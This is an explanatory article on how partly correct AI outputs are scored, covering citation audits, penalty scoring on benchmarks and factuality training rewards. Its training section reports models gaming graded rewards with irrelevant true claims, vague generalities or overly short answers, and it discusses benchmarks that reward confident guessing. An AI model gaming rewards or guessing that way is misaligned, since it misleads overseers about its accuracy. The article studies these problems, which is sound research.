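# Scoring half-right AI outputs: kinds of error in citations, law and code, and what a single right-or-wrong score hides

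## What a half-right output is and how it gets scored

AI language models often give answers that are partly right. Asked for sources, a model may name a real paper and get the year wrong, or put a real author next to a title that nobody ever published. Asked a legal question, it may cite a real case for something the court never held. An answer like this, with some correct parts and some incorrect ones, is a half-right output; "partially correct output" means the same thing. (In program verification, the mathematical proof that software does what its specification requires, "partial correctness" has a separate meaning: the program's result is right if the program halts.)

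Anyone who measures a model's error rate has to decide how to score half-right outputs. Researchers score them quite differently, and the choice can move the error rate on a single dataset from under 10% to over 90%.

### One reference, several scores

*Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, a paper at the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, includes this reference, shortened here: Sprague, Ye, Richardson and Durrett, *MuSR*, EMNLP 2023. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues flagged it in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, after scanning 4,841 papers for GPTZero, a company that sells citation-checking software. Ansari (2026) later classified it as "Partial Attribute Corruption" in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*.

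MuSR is a real dataset for testing how well language models reason over written narratives. The conference record for *MuSR* lists five authors (Zayne Sprague, Xi Ye, Kaj Bostrom, Swarat Chaudhuri and Greg Durrett) and gives the venue as ICLR 2024. The entry leaves out Bostrom and Chaudhuri, wrongly adds Kyle Richardson, and names the wrong conference and year.

The MuSR entry would pass an existence check because its title is correct. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used such a check to audit 111 million references, searching scholarly databases for each title and looking only for titles that match nothing. The same entry would be marked wrong by a check that requires every field to be right, where a field is one separately checkable part of a reference, such as the title or the year.

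Counting fields gives a score in between, but the exact score depends on the grader. Of the four fields (title, authors, venue and year), only the title is right, which gives 25%. But Sprague (2023) posted *MuSR* as a preprint on 24 October 2023, so a grader who accepts preprint dates would count the year as correct and give 50%. Also giving partial credit for the author list, where three of the four names are correct, raises the score to about 69%.

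The errors in this entry may not matter to a reader, who can find the paper from its title in seconds. *I spot-checked one of the flagged papers*, a comment on the forum Hacker News, notes that the entry was in the background section and that the argument didn't depend on it, and calls errors of this type "relatively harmless". The commenter also mentioned that a colleague had co-written the paper. *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) reports a similar response from the NeurIPS board to GPTZero's findings as a whole, that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. The board has a reputation to protect and GPTZero has a product to sell, so neither is a neutral judge of how serious the errors are.

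GPTZero labelled the entry "hallucinated", and the disagreement here is partly about what that word means. Shmatko and colleagues apply it to errors that language models commonly make and people rarely do, including dropping or adding authors, so their definition depends on a judgement about where an error came from. Zhao and colleagues use "hallucinated citations" for the rise in unmatched titles above the level before language models came into wide use. That rise is a property of a whole body of papers and does not classify any single reference. Neither definition measures how wrong a reference is, and a "hallucination rate" means little without its definition.

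### The same effect across 2,736 references

The effect is just as large in a medical audit of ChatGPT-5 by Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*. They turned 70 recommendations from four American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons guidelines into questions, covering hip fractures, rotator cuff injuries, hip dysplasia in children and cancer in the femur. In February and March 2026, five medical students each put all 70 questions to ChatGPT-5, with optional web search, and asked for supporting references. The 350 responses contained 2,736 references, a median of eight each.

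Each student then compared the references in their own responses with PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, on seven fields: title, authors, journal, year, volume, pages and PMID (PubMed's identification number). Any discrepancy made a field wrong. The results support at least four different error rates:

| What has to be right | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The reference exists | 195 of 2,736 references | 7.1% |
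| Each field, counted separately | 4,471 of 19,152 fields | 23.3% |
| All seven fields of a reference | 1,386 of 2,736 references | 50.7% |
| Every reference in a response | 322 of 350 responses | 92.0% |

The 23.3% comes from adding up the published field counts. It is less certain than the other figures because it is unclear from the paper whether those counts include the fields of fabricated references. All four rates describe the same outputs, so a headline writer could report either that ChatGPT-5 invents one reference in fourteen or that it gets a full set of references right one time in twelve.

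Subtracting the 195 fabricated references from the 1,386 flawed ones leaves 1,191 half-right references, or 44% of all the references. Each corresponds to a paper in PubMed but contains an error. They outnumber the fabrications six to one, and whether a scorer counts them as wrong accounts for almost all of the difference between a 7% error rate and a 51% one.

The PMID was wrong in 37.3% of references, the title in 30.7%, the pages in 27.5%, the volume in 25.6%, the journal in 18.9%, the author list in 16.2% and the year in 7.2%. If these errors were independent, only about 15% of references would have all seven fields right. In fact 49.3% did, so the errors must cluster in the same references. Bernstein and colleagues observed that when the journal was wrong, the volume and page numbers often were too. Titles tended to be cut short or blended with the titles of similar studies, and some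 PMIDs were off by a single digit.

The audit has weaknesses that affect all these numbers. A single student graded each response, so nobody can calculate rater agreement, which is how often independent graders give the same label. (Researchers often report it as kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.) The definition of a fabricated reference also included real studies that PubMed does not index, so the 7.1% may be too high.

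### The choices behind a score

Any such score rests on a handful of decisions, and published studies do not always spell them out.

The unit of scoring is whatever receives one verdict, such as a field, a reference, a whole response or a paper. For ordinary prose, many researchers use the atomic claim, a short statement taken from a longer text so that a grader can check it alone. Changing the unit can reverse a comparison between models. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), o3 does slightly better than GPT-4o when scored by claim, with 12.7% of its claims incorrect against 12.9%. It does worse when scored by response, with 22.0% of its responses containing at least one major incorrect claim against 20.6% of GPT-4o's. OpenAI also counted more correct claims per response for o3 (7.7 against 6.8), so part of the reversal may be because longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong.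 The severity of errors also matters, because the count by response ignores minor errors that the count by claim includes.

A scorer must also choose which parts to check. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) count works that do not exist and substantial mismatches in the author list, but deliberately ignore differences in venue and year. They would therefore miss two of the three faults in the MuSR entry. Bernstein and colleagues checked seven fields but not whether the cited study backed the medical advice, so they call their 49.3% an upper bound on how reliable the citations are.

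The kinds of error a study can find also depend on what it checks. Checking only whether an item exists detects fabrication, which means naming a source, court case, software package or function that does not exist, but misses the other three kinds described here. In a substitution, the model gives a real item, or a detail of one, where a different real item was meant. In a detail error, the intended item is still identifiable, but something about it is wrong, such as a year, a page or a parameter. In a support error, which legal researchers call misgrounding, the model cites a real source for a claim that the source does not back.

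The matching rule defines what counts as agreement between a part and the record, which record to consult, and what a failed search means. The treatment of failed searches can affect the score more than the rest of the rule. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors*, first reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers led nowhere, then re-audited the same papers and put the share of fabricated references at 0.14%. The original software had read the citations from PDF files, where lost spaces joined identifiers to the words after them, and had treated the broken identifiers as invented. Of the 939 citations it had labelled phantoms, 652 led to exactly the work cited and none was a fabrication. For the second audit, İlter used the papers' source files and never took a failed lookup as evidence that a work does not exist.

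When agreement is a matter of degree, someone also has to choose the threshold at which "close" counts as "correct". İlter compares titles by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. Similarity of at least 85% is a match, and anything from 50% to 85% is a partial match. Of the 13 fabrications in the re-audit, eight were partial matches because their titles resembled real ones. The MuSR entry's title matches in full, so the first pass would mark it "verified". Its authors would not be checked, because İlter's procedure compares authors only for references that fail the first pass.

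Thresholds set in words are less exact. Whether the MuSR author list is a "substantial" mismatch by Russinovich and colleagues' standard is a judgement call. Shmatko and colleagues list dropped authors as one sign of a hallucinated citation, yet one of their examples of a merely "flawed" citation is missing an author.

Aggregation is the step that turns many small verdicts into one number. Take a reference with $K$ fields, and let $c_k$ be 1 if field $k$ is correct and 0 if it is not. Then:

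- the all-or-nothing score is the product $c_1 c_2 \cdots c_K$, which is 1 only if every field is right;
- the part-count score is the average $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k c_k$;
- a harm-weighted score is $1 - \sum_k w_k (1 - c_k)$, where the severity weight $w_k$ says how much an error in field $k$ costs, and the weights add up to 1.

When its four fields are graded strictly, the MuSR entry scores 0 if the field scores are multiplied and 0.25 if they are averaged. If the title gets a weight of 0.7, because it alone is enough to find the paper, and the other fields get 0.1 each, the entry scores 0.7. These weights are made up for illustration, and a grader who cares about credit to authors would choose others.

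Aggregating references into papers has the same effect, because a small failure rate per reference adds up over a long bibliography. Russinovich and colleagues found that failures under their definition usually affected less than 1% of references in accepted papers at four computer science conferences. Yet in 2025, roughly one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers contained at least two such failures.

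A scorer must also decide how to treat abstention, where the model declines to answer or responds "I don't know". A score that counts only right answers treats an abstention the same as a confident wrong answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model o4-mini was right on 24% of the questions and wrong on 75%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22% and wrong on only 26%, because gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half of them.

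There are four views on how to score a half-right output. Some people want one right-or-wrong verdict per output, because they think a source, a legal authority or a program either does its job or doesn't. Others would count the correct parts, so that an answer with six of seven fields right scores higher than one with none right. A third group would report each kind of error separately, because an invented source and a wrong page number need different fixes and a single total doesn't show which of them a model produces. A fourth would keep a single total but weight each error by the harm it does, so that a mistake that misleads a doctor or a judge lowers the score far more than one a reader can fix with a quick search.

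## The case for all-or-nothing scoring

The argument for a single right-or-wrong score starts from what the output is for. A reference should lead a reader to a source. If the source doesn't exist, a plausible author and page range don't help, and they may do harm by making the reference look checked. Similarly, a client who knows that a legal memo contains a false statement, but not where, has to recheck the whole memo, so a memo that is 95% right may save little more time than one that is 80% right.

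Several benchmarks in the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, follow this logic. In GDP.pdf, where models answer questions about long professional documents, a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion. In Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 legal tasks, one material hallucination reduces the score for a task to zero, even if the work meets all the other criteria. Coding benchmarks commonly require a program to pass every test.

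Yes-or-no verdicts are also cheap to produce and, for clear factual questions, easy to repeat. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026), language models from three companies marked short factual answers as correct or incorrect, and all three gave the same verdict 98.9% of the time. Other researchers had already removed ambiguous items from the question set, so this is close to the best case. When Artificial Analysis (2026) switched its automated answer checks to a newer model in August, most of the models it tests shifted by less than a point on its overall index, though one rose by 2.7.

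### Counting invented references in 2.5 million papers

The audit by Zhao and colleagues best shows what a simple test can do at scale. They checked each reference's title in up to four rounds.

1. Software searched for similar titles in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large scholarly databases. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed entries that were probably not academic references at all. That cut the unmatched share to 2.33%.
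3. The researchers extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search, which left 1.54% unmatched.
4. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar. A reference passed if they found a clear match, or consistent evidence that several papers had cited a work with the same title.

A title that fails all four rounds may still be real. İlter's first audit went wrong by treating failed lookups as inventions, and a pipeline running over 111 million references is bound to produce many failed lookups. Zhao and colleagues get around this by comparing periods. The unmatched share was roughly flat until late 2022, before language models came into wide use, so they treat that level as the ordinary error rate of their method and count only the excess. They estimate it with a regression, but the core of the calculation is a subtraction:

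$$\text{invented share in month } t \approx u_t - u_{\text{before 2023}}$$

where $u$ is the share of references that remain unmatched. The results for August 2025, the last month of data, differ a lot between archives.

| Archive | Papers | References | Invented share | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
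| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (journal articles, 10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN has by far the highest rate, but PubMed Central accounts for nearly two thirds of the monthly total. PubMed Central's figure must have been scaled up from the sample, because the sample holds only about 280,000 references a month, and 0.27% of those is under 800. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend continued from September to December.

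They call this a lower bound, mainly because they check only the title. The count would therefore miss the MuSR entry, as well as any reference to a real paper that doesn't support the claim it is attached to. Zhao and colleagues believe this second error is more common than invented titles. The Google Scholar round also misses some invented references, because if several papers copy the same one, the copies can serve as evidence that the work exists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them, so an existence test becomes less reliable as invented references spread.

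It is hard to know how many half-right references the test passes. Zhao and colleagues, citing an earlier analysis of arXiv, consider real titles with wrong details a minor problem compared with the numbers they report. In the orthopaedic audit of ChatGPT-5, flawed references to real papers outnumbered fabrications six to one. Both could be true, because the audit looked at raw model output and authors may correct some details before they publish.

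The estimate could also be too high, because it assumes that without language models the unmatched share would have stayed at its 2022 level. Any other change in what people cite, or in what the databases cover, would then count as invention. Some independent evidence supports the assumption. Across arXiv's subfields, the invented share is higher where abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing, with a correlation of 0.44.

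Because the test is so simple, Zhao and colleagues could use it on enough papers to see how the problem was distributed. They found that it was spread across many authors rather than concentrated among a few careless ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Either change would have been hard to detect in an audit of a few hundred papers.

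The same simplicity loses information. An invented title may come with invented authors or with real ones. The second case is half right, but a single verdict hides that. Zhao and colleagues looked at the author names separately and found patterns that the headline figure doesn't show. Names in invented references were only 22.2% less likely than others to match a real researcher, and the real researchers who received this false credit had 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable genuine references.

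Organisers of conferences and preprint servers also have to decide what a failed reference means for the paper that cites it. The NeurIPS board's view that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content is compatible with all-or-nothing scoring, as long as the score applies to the reference and not to the whole paper. Using the title test to reject papers would be much riskier, because some unmatched titles belong to real works that the databases miss. Researchers studying millions of references can correct for these by subtracting a baseline, but that correction wouldn't stop an individual paper from being wrongly rejected.

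Existing screening stops only some invented references. ArXiv's moderators do not systematically audit reference lists, but the manuscripts they reject tend to contain more invented references. Among 30,981 rejected manuscripts, the invented share reached 2.2% by August 2025, which Zhao and colleagues put at 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. They estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv still get through. Journals do no better. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to publication, and 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

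### Yes-or-no rewards in training

Some researchers think strict scores have a separate advantage when developers use them to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring system gives each a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. If the score has a loophole, the model tends to learn to exploit it. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) argue that graded rewards for factual accuracy have more loopholes than a yes-or-no reward.

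The researchers trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on factual prompts from real conversations with chatbots. Before training, they saved up to ten relevant web pages for each prompt. During training, software picked out the eight passages most relevant to each response, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the response contradicted them. The reward was 1 if it found no contradictions and 0 if it found any, so a long biography with one wrong date got the same reward as a page of made-up claims. The check was also two to four times as fast as one that splits each response into atomic claims, because the larger model had to process the response only once.

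Chen and colleagues compared this with two graded rewards. The first, VeriScore, is a part-count score that measures the share of a response's claims that the web pages support. The second is a language model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of more and less accurate responses. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval, in the last column, uses a language model to judge the quality of open-ended answers, and higher scores are better.

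| Training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Quality rating, 0 to 10 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

On long answers, the all-or-nothing reward beats the part-count reward by only about three points, or nine for the smaller model. The two rewards differ more in their side effects. The model trained on the share of supported claims lost 12.5 points on AlpacaEval. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its having learned to raise its score by adding true but irrelevant statements, or by replacing specific details with generalities that nobody would dispute. In biographies, the all-or-nothing model made fewer claims on average (13.6 instead of 30.0) but almost as many correct ones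 (8.6 instead of 8.8).

The two rewards in this comparison differ in several ways. VeriScore checks whether the evidence supports each claim, while the all-or-nothing reward checks whether the evidence contradicts anything in the response. To separate the effects of these differences, Chen and colleagues tested intermediate versions. When Qwen3-32B rated factual accuracy from 0 to 10 instead of giving a yes or no, the model in training learned to write in styles that Qwen3-32B rated highly. When the reward was the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, the model drifted towards true but less relevant statements. They also made VeriScore pass-or-fail, with a pass mark of 50%, and quality still suffered. That version has only two grades but isn't all-or-nothing, because a response can pass with many unsupported claims. Having two grades is therefore not enough to prevent gaming.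 The all-or-nothing reward's protection may come from its strictness, from checking the response as a whole, or from both.

The best reply to this argument comes from the same experiments, because the model can game the all-or-nothing reward too. The easiest way to avoid every error is to write very little. What prevents this is a second term in the training objective, which penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour:

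$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' behaviour differs, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In one set of runs, the model collapsed into short, uninformative answers when $\beta$ was 0.001, and raising it to 0.003 stopped this. But the main Qwen3-8B results used 0.001, so no single value is safe everywhere, and a strict reward is harder to exploit only when the penalty is well chosen.

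Strict scoring has another drawback in training. The method that Chen and colleagues used relies on differences between responses to the same prompt. If every response contains at least one error, they all get 0, and training does not favor a response with one mistake over a response with ten. This happens most on hard prompts, where partial credit would still provide a signal.

Scoring for training also differs from scoring for evaluation. Chen and colleagues' results support all-or-nothing rewards for training on long answers, but they judged success by the share of atomic claims that were wrong, which is a finer, part-count measure. The danger of gaming extends to public benchmarks if developers train towards them, but not to a researcher's audit of finished outputs.

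### Changing what a wrong answer costs

Unlike an ordinary right-or-wrong score, Chen and colleagues' reward gives a model that says "I don't know" the full 1, the same as for a correct answer. After training, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of knowledge about entities. It had rarely declined before. When it did answer, it was right 40.2% of the time, up from 22.3%.

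Most benchmarks do the reverse and give an abstention the same score as a wrong answer. The paper behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which Adam Kalai and three co-authors published in September 2025, sets out why this matters. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. A model that has an answer with probability $p$ of being right expects

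$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p$$

points from giving it, and 0 from declining. Since $p$ is greater than 0 for any answer with some chance of being right, guessing always has the higher expected score.

For example, a model that knows nothing about when someone was born has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing the date. By guessing on 1,000 such questions, it would gain nearly three points and make about 997 false statements without lowering its score. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

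OpenAI's researchers found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. They argue that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't change developers' incentives while the main leaderboards keep rewarding guesses.

Their remedy keeps the right-or-wrong labels and changes the payoffs. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points and an abstention still scores 0, the expected score from answering is $p - k(1-p)$. Answering is worthwhile only when this is at least 0:

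$$p - k(1-p) \ge 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p(1+k) \ge k \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge \frac{k}{k+1}$$

With $k = 4$, a model should answer only if it is at least 80% confident. With $k = 1$ the threshold is 50%, with $k = 9$ it is 90%, and with $k = 0$ the rule turns back into ordinary accuracy. The formula also works in the other direction. A benchmark designer who wants answers only above confidence $t$ can set the penalty to $t/(1-t)$. (For a threshold of 75% that gives a penalty of 3. The paper lists it as 2, which is a slip.)

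Chen and colleagues' reward is at the far end of this scale, equivalent to an infinitely large $k$. A correct answer and an abstention both earn 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so a model can never gain by answering, and it loses on average whenever there is any chance of error. The model still answers only because it is also penalised for changing its behaviour.

Nobody has a principled way to choose $k$. OpenAI's researchers say the ideal penalty might reflect the real harm of a mistake, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. They propose stating the threshold in the instructions instead, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. A model could then adjust how readily it answers, and one model might score best at every threshold. If the threshold stays hidden, the ranking depends on the penalty, with a small one favoring models that answer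 readily and a large one favoring those that hold back. The best $k$ also depends on the task. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announces a benchmark with such a penalty, Artificial Analysis accepts that attempts that might fail are useful when writing new code, though not when stating facts.

Do Rosario and colleagues applied a penalty of 4 to three commercial products that answer questions from a customer's own documents. They gave each product the same 1,000 documents and asked 1,000 questions three times. Google's Gemini product was right most often (96.8%), followed by OpenAI's (94.8%) and CustomGPT.ai's (86.6%). With the penalty, OpenAI's product came first with 0.862 points per question, ahead of Gemini with 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai with 0.767.

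Part of the change comes from a separate rule. The documents did not contain the answers to 18 of the questions, and any attempt to answer those counted as wrong, even if it was correct. Gemini attempted nearly all of them. Without this rule the order would be the same, but by the published figures OpenAI's product would lead Gemini by only about 0.87 to 0.85. Even with the rule, their difference narrowly misses statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which came last, so the ranking doesn't favor their employer. They did not tell the products about the penalty, so they measured how cautious each product is by default, not how well it could follow a stated threshold.

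### AA-Omniscience

The benchmark that has done most to make this kind of scoring visible is AA-Omniscience, which tests what models know without access to the web. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, used 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software, each with one short answer. Their main score is

$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

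where $c$ is the number of correct answers, $p$ the number of partly correct ones, $i$ the number of incorrect ones and $a$ the number of abstentions. (The letter $p$ is a count here, not a probability.) This is penalty scoring with $k = 1$. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0.

Partly correct answers fall below the cutoff for credit, so they score 0, the same as "I don't know". The category covers only answers that are accurate and nearly complete but given at the wrong level of detail. If the correct answer to a question about the heat content of coal coke is 24.8, then "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. A half-right answer, with one true part and one false part, would normally count as wrong because it contradicts the reference answer.

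Even this small middle category is difficult to apply. In one example from the grading model's instructions, the correct version number of a software library is 1.5.0 and the model answers "1.5". The instructions describe this answer as correct but incomplete, then mark it incorrect. They also count "100.2 million" as correct when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" as only partly correct when the reference is 28 million. Strict labels are easy to apply consistently when an answer is plainly right or wrong, but near the boundary each judgement call moves the score by one or two points.

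Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which they define as

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all its answers. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined. At the launch in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39% each, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus was right on only 36% of the questions but guessed less, and it came first with an index of 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above 0, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness of the score.

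Models have improved a great deal since then, but those that know more still don't necessarily guess less. In October 2026 the company released a new version with 3,000 questions, after removing those that had become too easy. In the results, published as Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy at 68% but is third on the net score (the new name for the index), with 46. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the net score with 54 and has a hallucination rate of 11%. The other figures in this table are calculated from the published scores and are approximate because those scores are rounded.

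| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Declined or partly correct | about 10% | about 37% |
| Hallucination rate | about 70% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Which model looks better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.1 would be ahead if the penalty were less than about half the credit for a right answer. At a penalty of 4, it would score about −20, against roughly 40 for Gemini 4 Carbon. A hospital and a quiz team could reasonably choose different models from the same data.

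A single net score can also rise while a model becomes more prone to guess. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. Its additional correct answers outweighed the extra wrong guesses.

The hallucination rate is no better as a score on its own. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis. It almost never gave a wrong answer to a question it couldn't get right, but that does not mean it knew much.

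The hallucination rate can even get worse when a model improves. If a model gets 68 of 100 questions right, gets 22 wrong and declines 10, roughly the figures for Claude Fable 5.1, its hallucination rate is 22 out of the 32 it didn't get right, or 69%. If it then answers one of the declined questions correctly, the rate rises to 22 out of 31, or 71%, although the model has made no new mistakes. This affects Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, which counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately, with weights of 10% and 5%. In this example, the extra correct answer adds 0.1 points through accuracy and subtracts about 0.11 through the hallucination rate.

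Penalty scoring fixes the incentive to guess, but it still deducts the same amount for every wrong answer. On AA-Omniscience, a model loses one point whether it writes "1.5" instead of "1.5.0" or places a farm from a 1963 Arkansas court case in the wrong county. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that their analysis does not distinguish large errors from small ones. They also note that it would be natural to consider the number of falsehoods in a long answer, such as a biography, whereas their framework treats one falsehood and twenty alike.

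When outputs are half-right, a penalty for wrong answers makes the choice of what counts as wrong matter more. With a penalty of 4 points per wrong reference, ChatGPT-5 would earn about 64 points per 100 references in the orthopaedic audit if only fabricated references counted as wrong (7.1% of references). It would lose about 153 points if a reference with any wrong field counted as wrong (50.7%).

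## The case for counting the correct parts

A scorer who counts correct parts doesn't have to decide how many flaws make a whole reference wrong. A reference with one wrong field scores much higher than one with no correct fields. That difference matters because a researcher could repair the first in a minute but would have to throw the second away.

Counting the correct parts also shows where errors occur, which a single verdict on the whole output cannot. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checked model-written biographies claim by claim and found that claims near the end were wrong more often than claims near the beginning.

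### Fields and atomic claims

A reference comes with its parts already separated. Its part-count score is its field accuracy, the number of correct fields divided by the number that apply. (A volume number, for example, doesn't apply to a preprint.)

Prose has no ready-made fields, so researchers have to create the parts. Min and colleagues split each biography into atomic claims (they call them atomic facts) and checked each claim against Wikipedia. The score of a response $y$ is

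$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

where $A_y$ is the list of claims in the response and $C$ is the source that the checker consults. The term in the sum is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers.

Min and colleagues scored individual claims because even a single sentence is often only partly right. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% mixed supported and unsupported claims. The researchers could have labelled these sentences "partly supported", but they expected graders to disagree about when to use the label. In their tests, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based product Perplexity 71.5%. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system, so an all-or-nothing score for each biography would probably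 have put all three systems close to zero.

Field accuracy and FActScore treat omissions differently. A missing field lowers field accuracy, but a missing fact does not lower a FActScore, so a model can raise its FActScore by writing less. Later methods such as SAFE and VeriScore, both from 2024, add a measure of how much the response covers. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, set out the usual version. If the source supports $S$ of a response's $T$ claims, then

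$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}$$

where $P$ is precision, $R_K$ is recall, and $K$ is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. With $K = 20$, a response with ten claims, all supported, has a precision of 100% but an $F_1@K$ of only 0.67. A response with 20 supported claims out of 30 scores 0.80.

Amatya and colleagues found a clear example of why the extra term is needed. They trained the same small model with five published methods for improving factual accuracy. One method, FAITH, cut biographies to an average of 0.6 claims each. It had the highest precision of the five but the lowest $F_1@K$.

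The newer formula also involves arbitrary choices. Researchers often set $K$ to the median number of claims among the models they are testing, and Amatya and colleagues found that using a different set of models could shift $F_1@K$ by more than 0.1 for identical responses. The formula also gives credit for any true claim, relevant or not. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for the methods that write long answers. *Beyond Precision* (2026) replaces $K$ with a list of facts, taken from retrieved documents, that a good answer to the question should cover.

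### 931 papers and nine fields

Counting correct parts is easier to test on references, because publishers' records supply both the parts and the right answers. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) covers 931 papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. The sample included 393 highly cited papers, 347 little-cited ones and 191 that had appeared in 2025 or 2026. The researchers gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of each paper and asked for a reference in BibTeX, a text format that many scientists use to store references. All three models could search the web. Their makers have since released stronger models.

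The 2,793 resulting entries had up to nine fields each: entry type (such as journal article), author, title, year, venue, volume, issue number, pages and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). Each field received one of six labels. Software settled 93.6% of the cases by comparing the fields with the published records. A small Google model judged the rest, and a person who relabelled a sample agreed with 80% of the model's labels.

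| Label | Meaning | Share of applicable fields |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Matches the record of any version of the paper | 83.6% |
| Missing | The record has a value and the model gave none | 10.1% |
| Partially correct | Overlaps with the record, such as a shortened title | 3.5% |
| Fabricated | No real source has this value | 1.8% |
| Substituted | The value comes from a different paper or version | 1.0% |
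| Not applicable | The paper has no such field | left out |

Field accuracy was 83.6%, counting only fully correct fields. Half credit for partially correct fields would raise it only to about 85%, because each field is a small part of the total. Splitting an output into parts still leaves borderline cases, but each one matters less.

Only 50.9% of entries had every field right. The average entry had about 8.3 applicable fields (23,103 fields across 2,793 entries). If errors were independent, the expected share of perfect entries would be

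$$0.836^{8.3} \approx 0.23$$

or 23%. The real share was more than twice that, so errors cluster in the same entries, as they did in the orthopaedic audit.

Some papers are harder than others, which explains some of the clustering. Field accuracy was 92.7% for highly cited papers, 82.0% for little-cited ones and 65.0% for recent ones. Repeating the calculation separately for each group raises the expected share of perfect entries to about 30%, still far below 50.9%.

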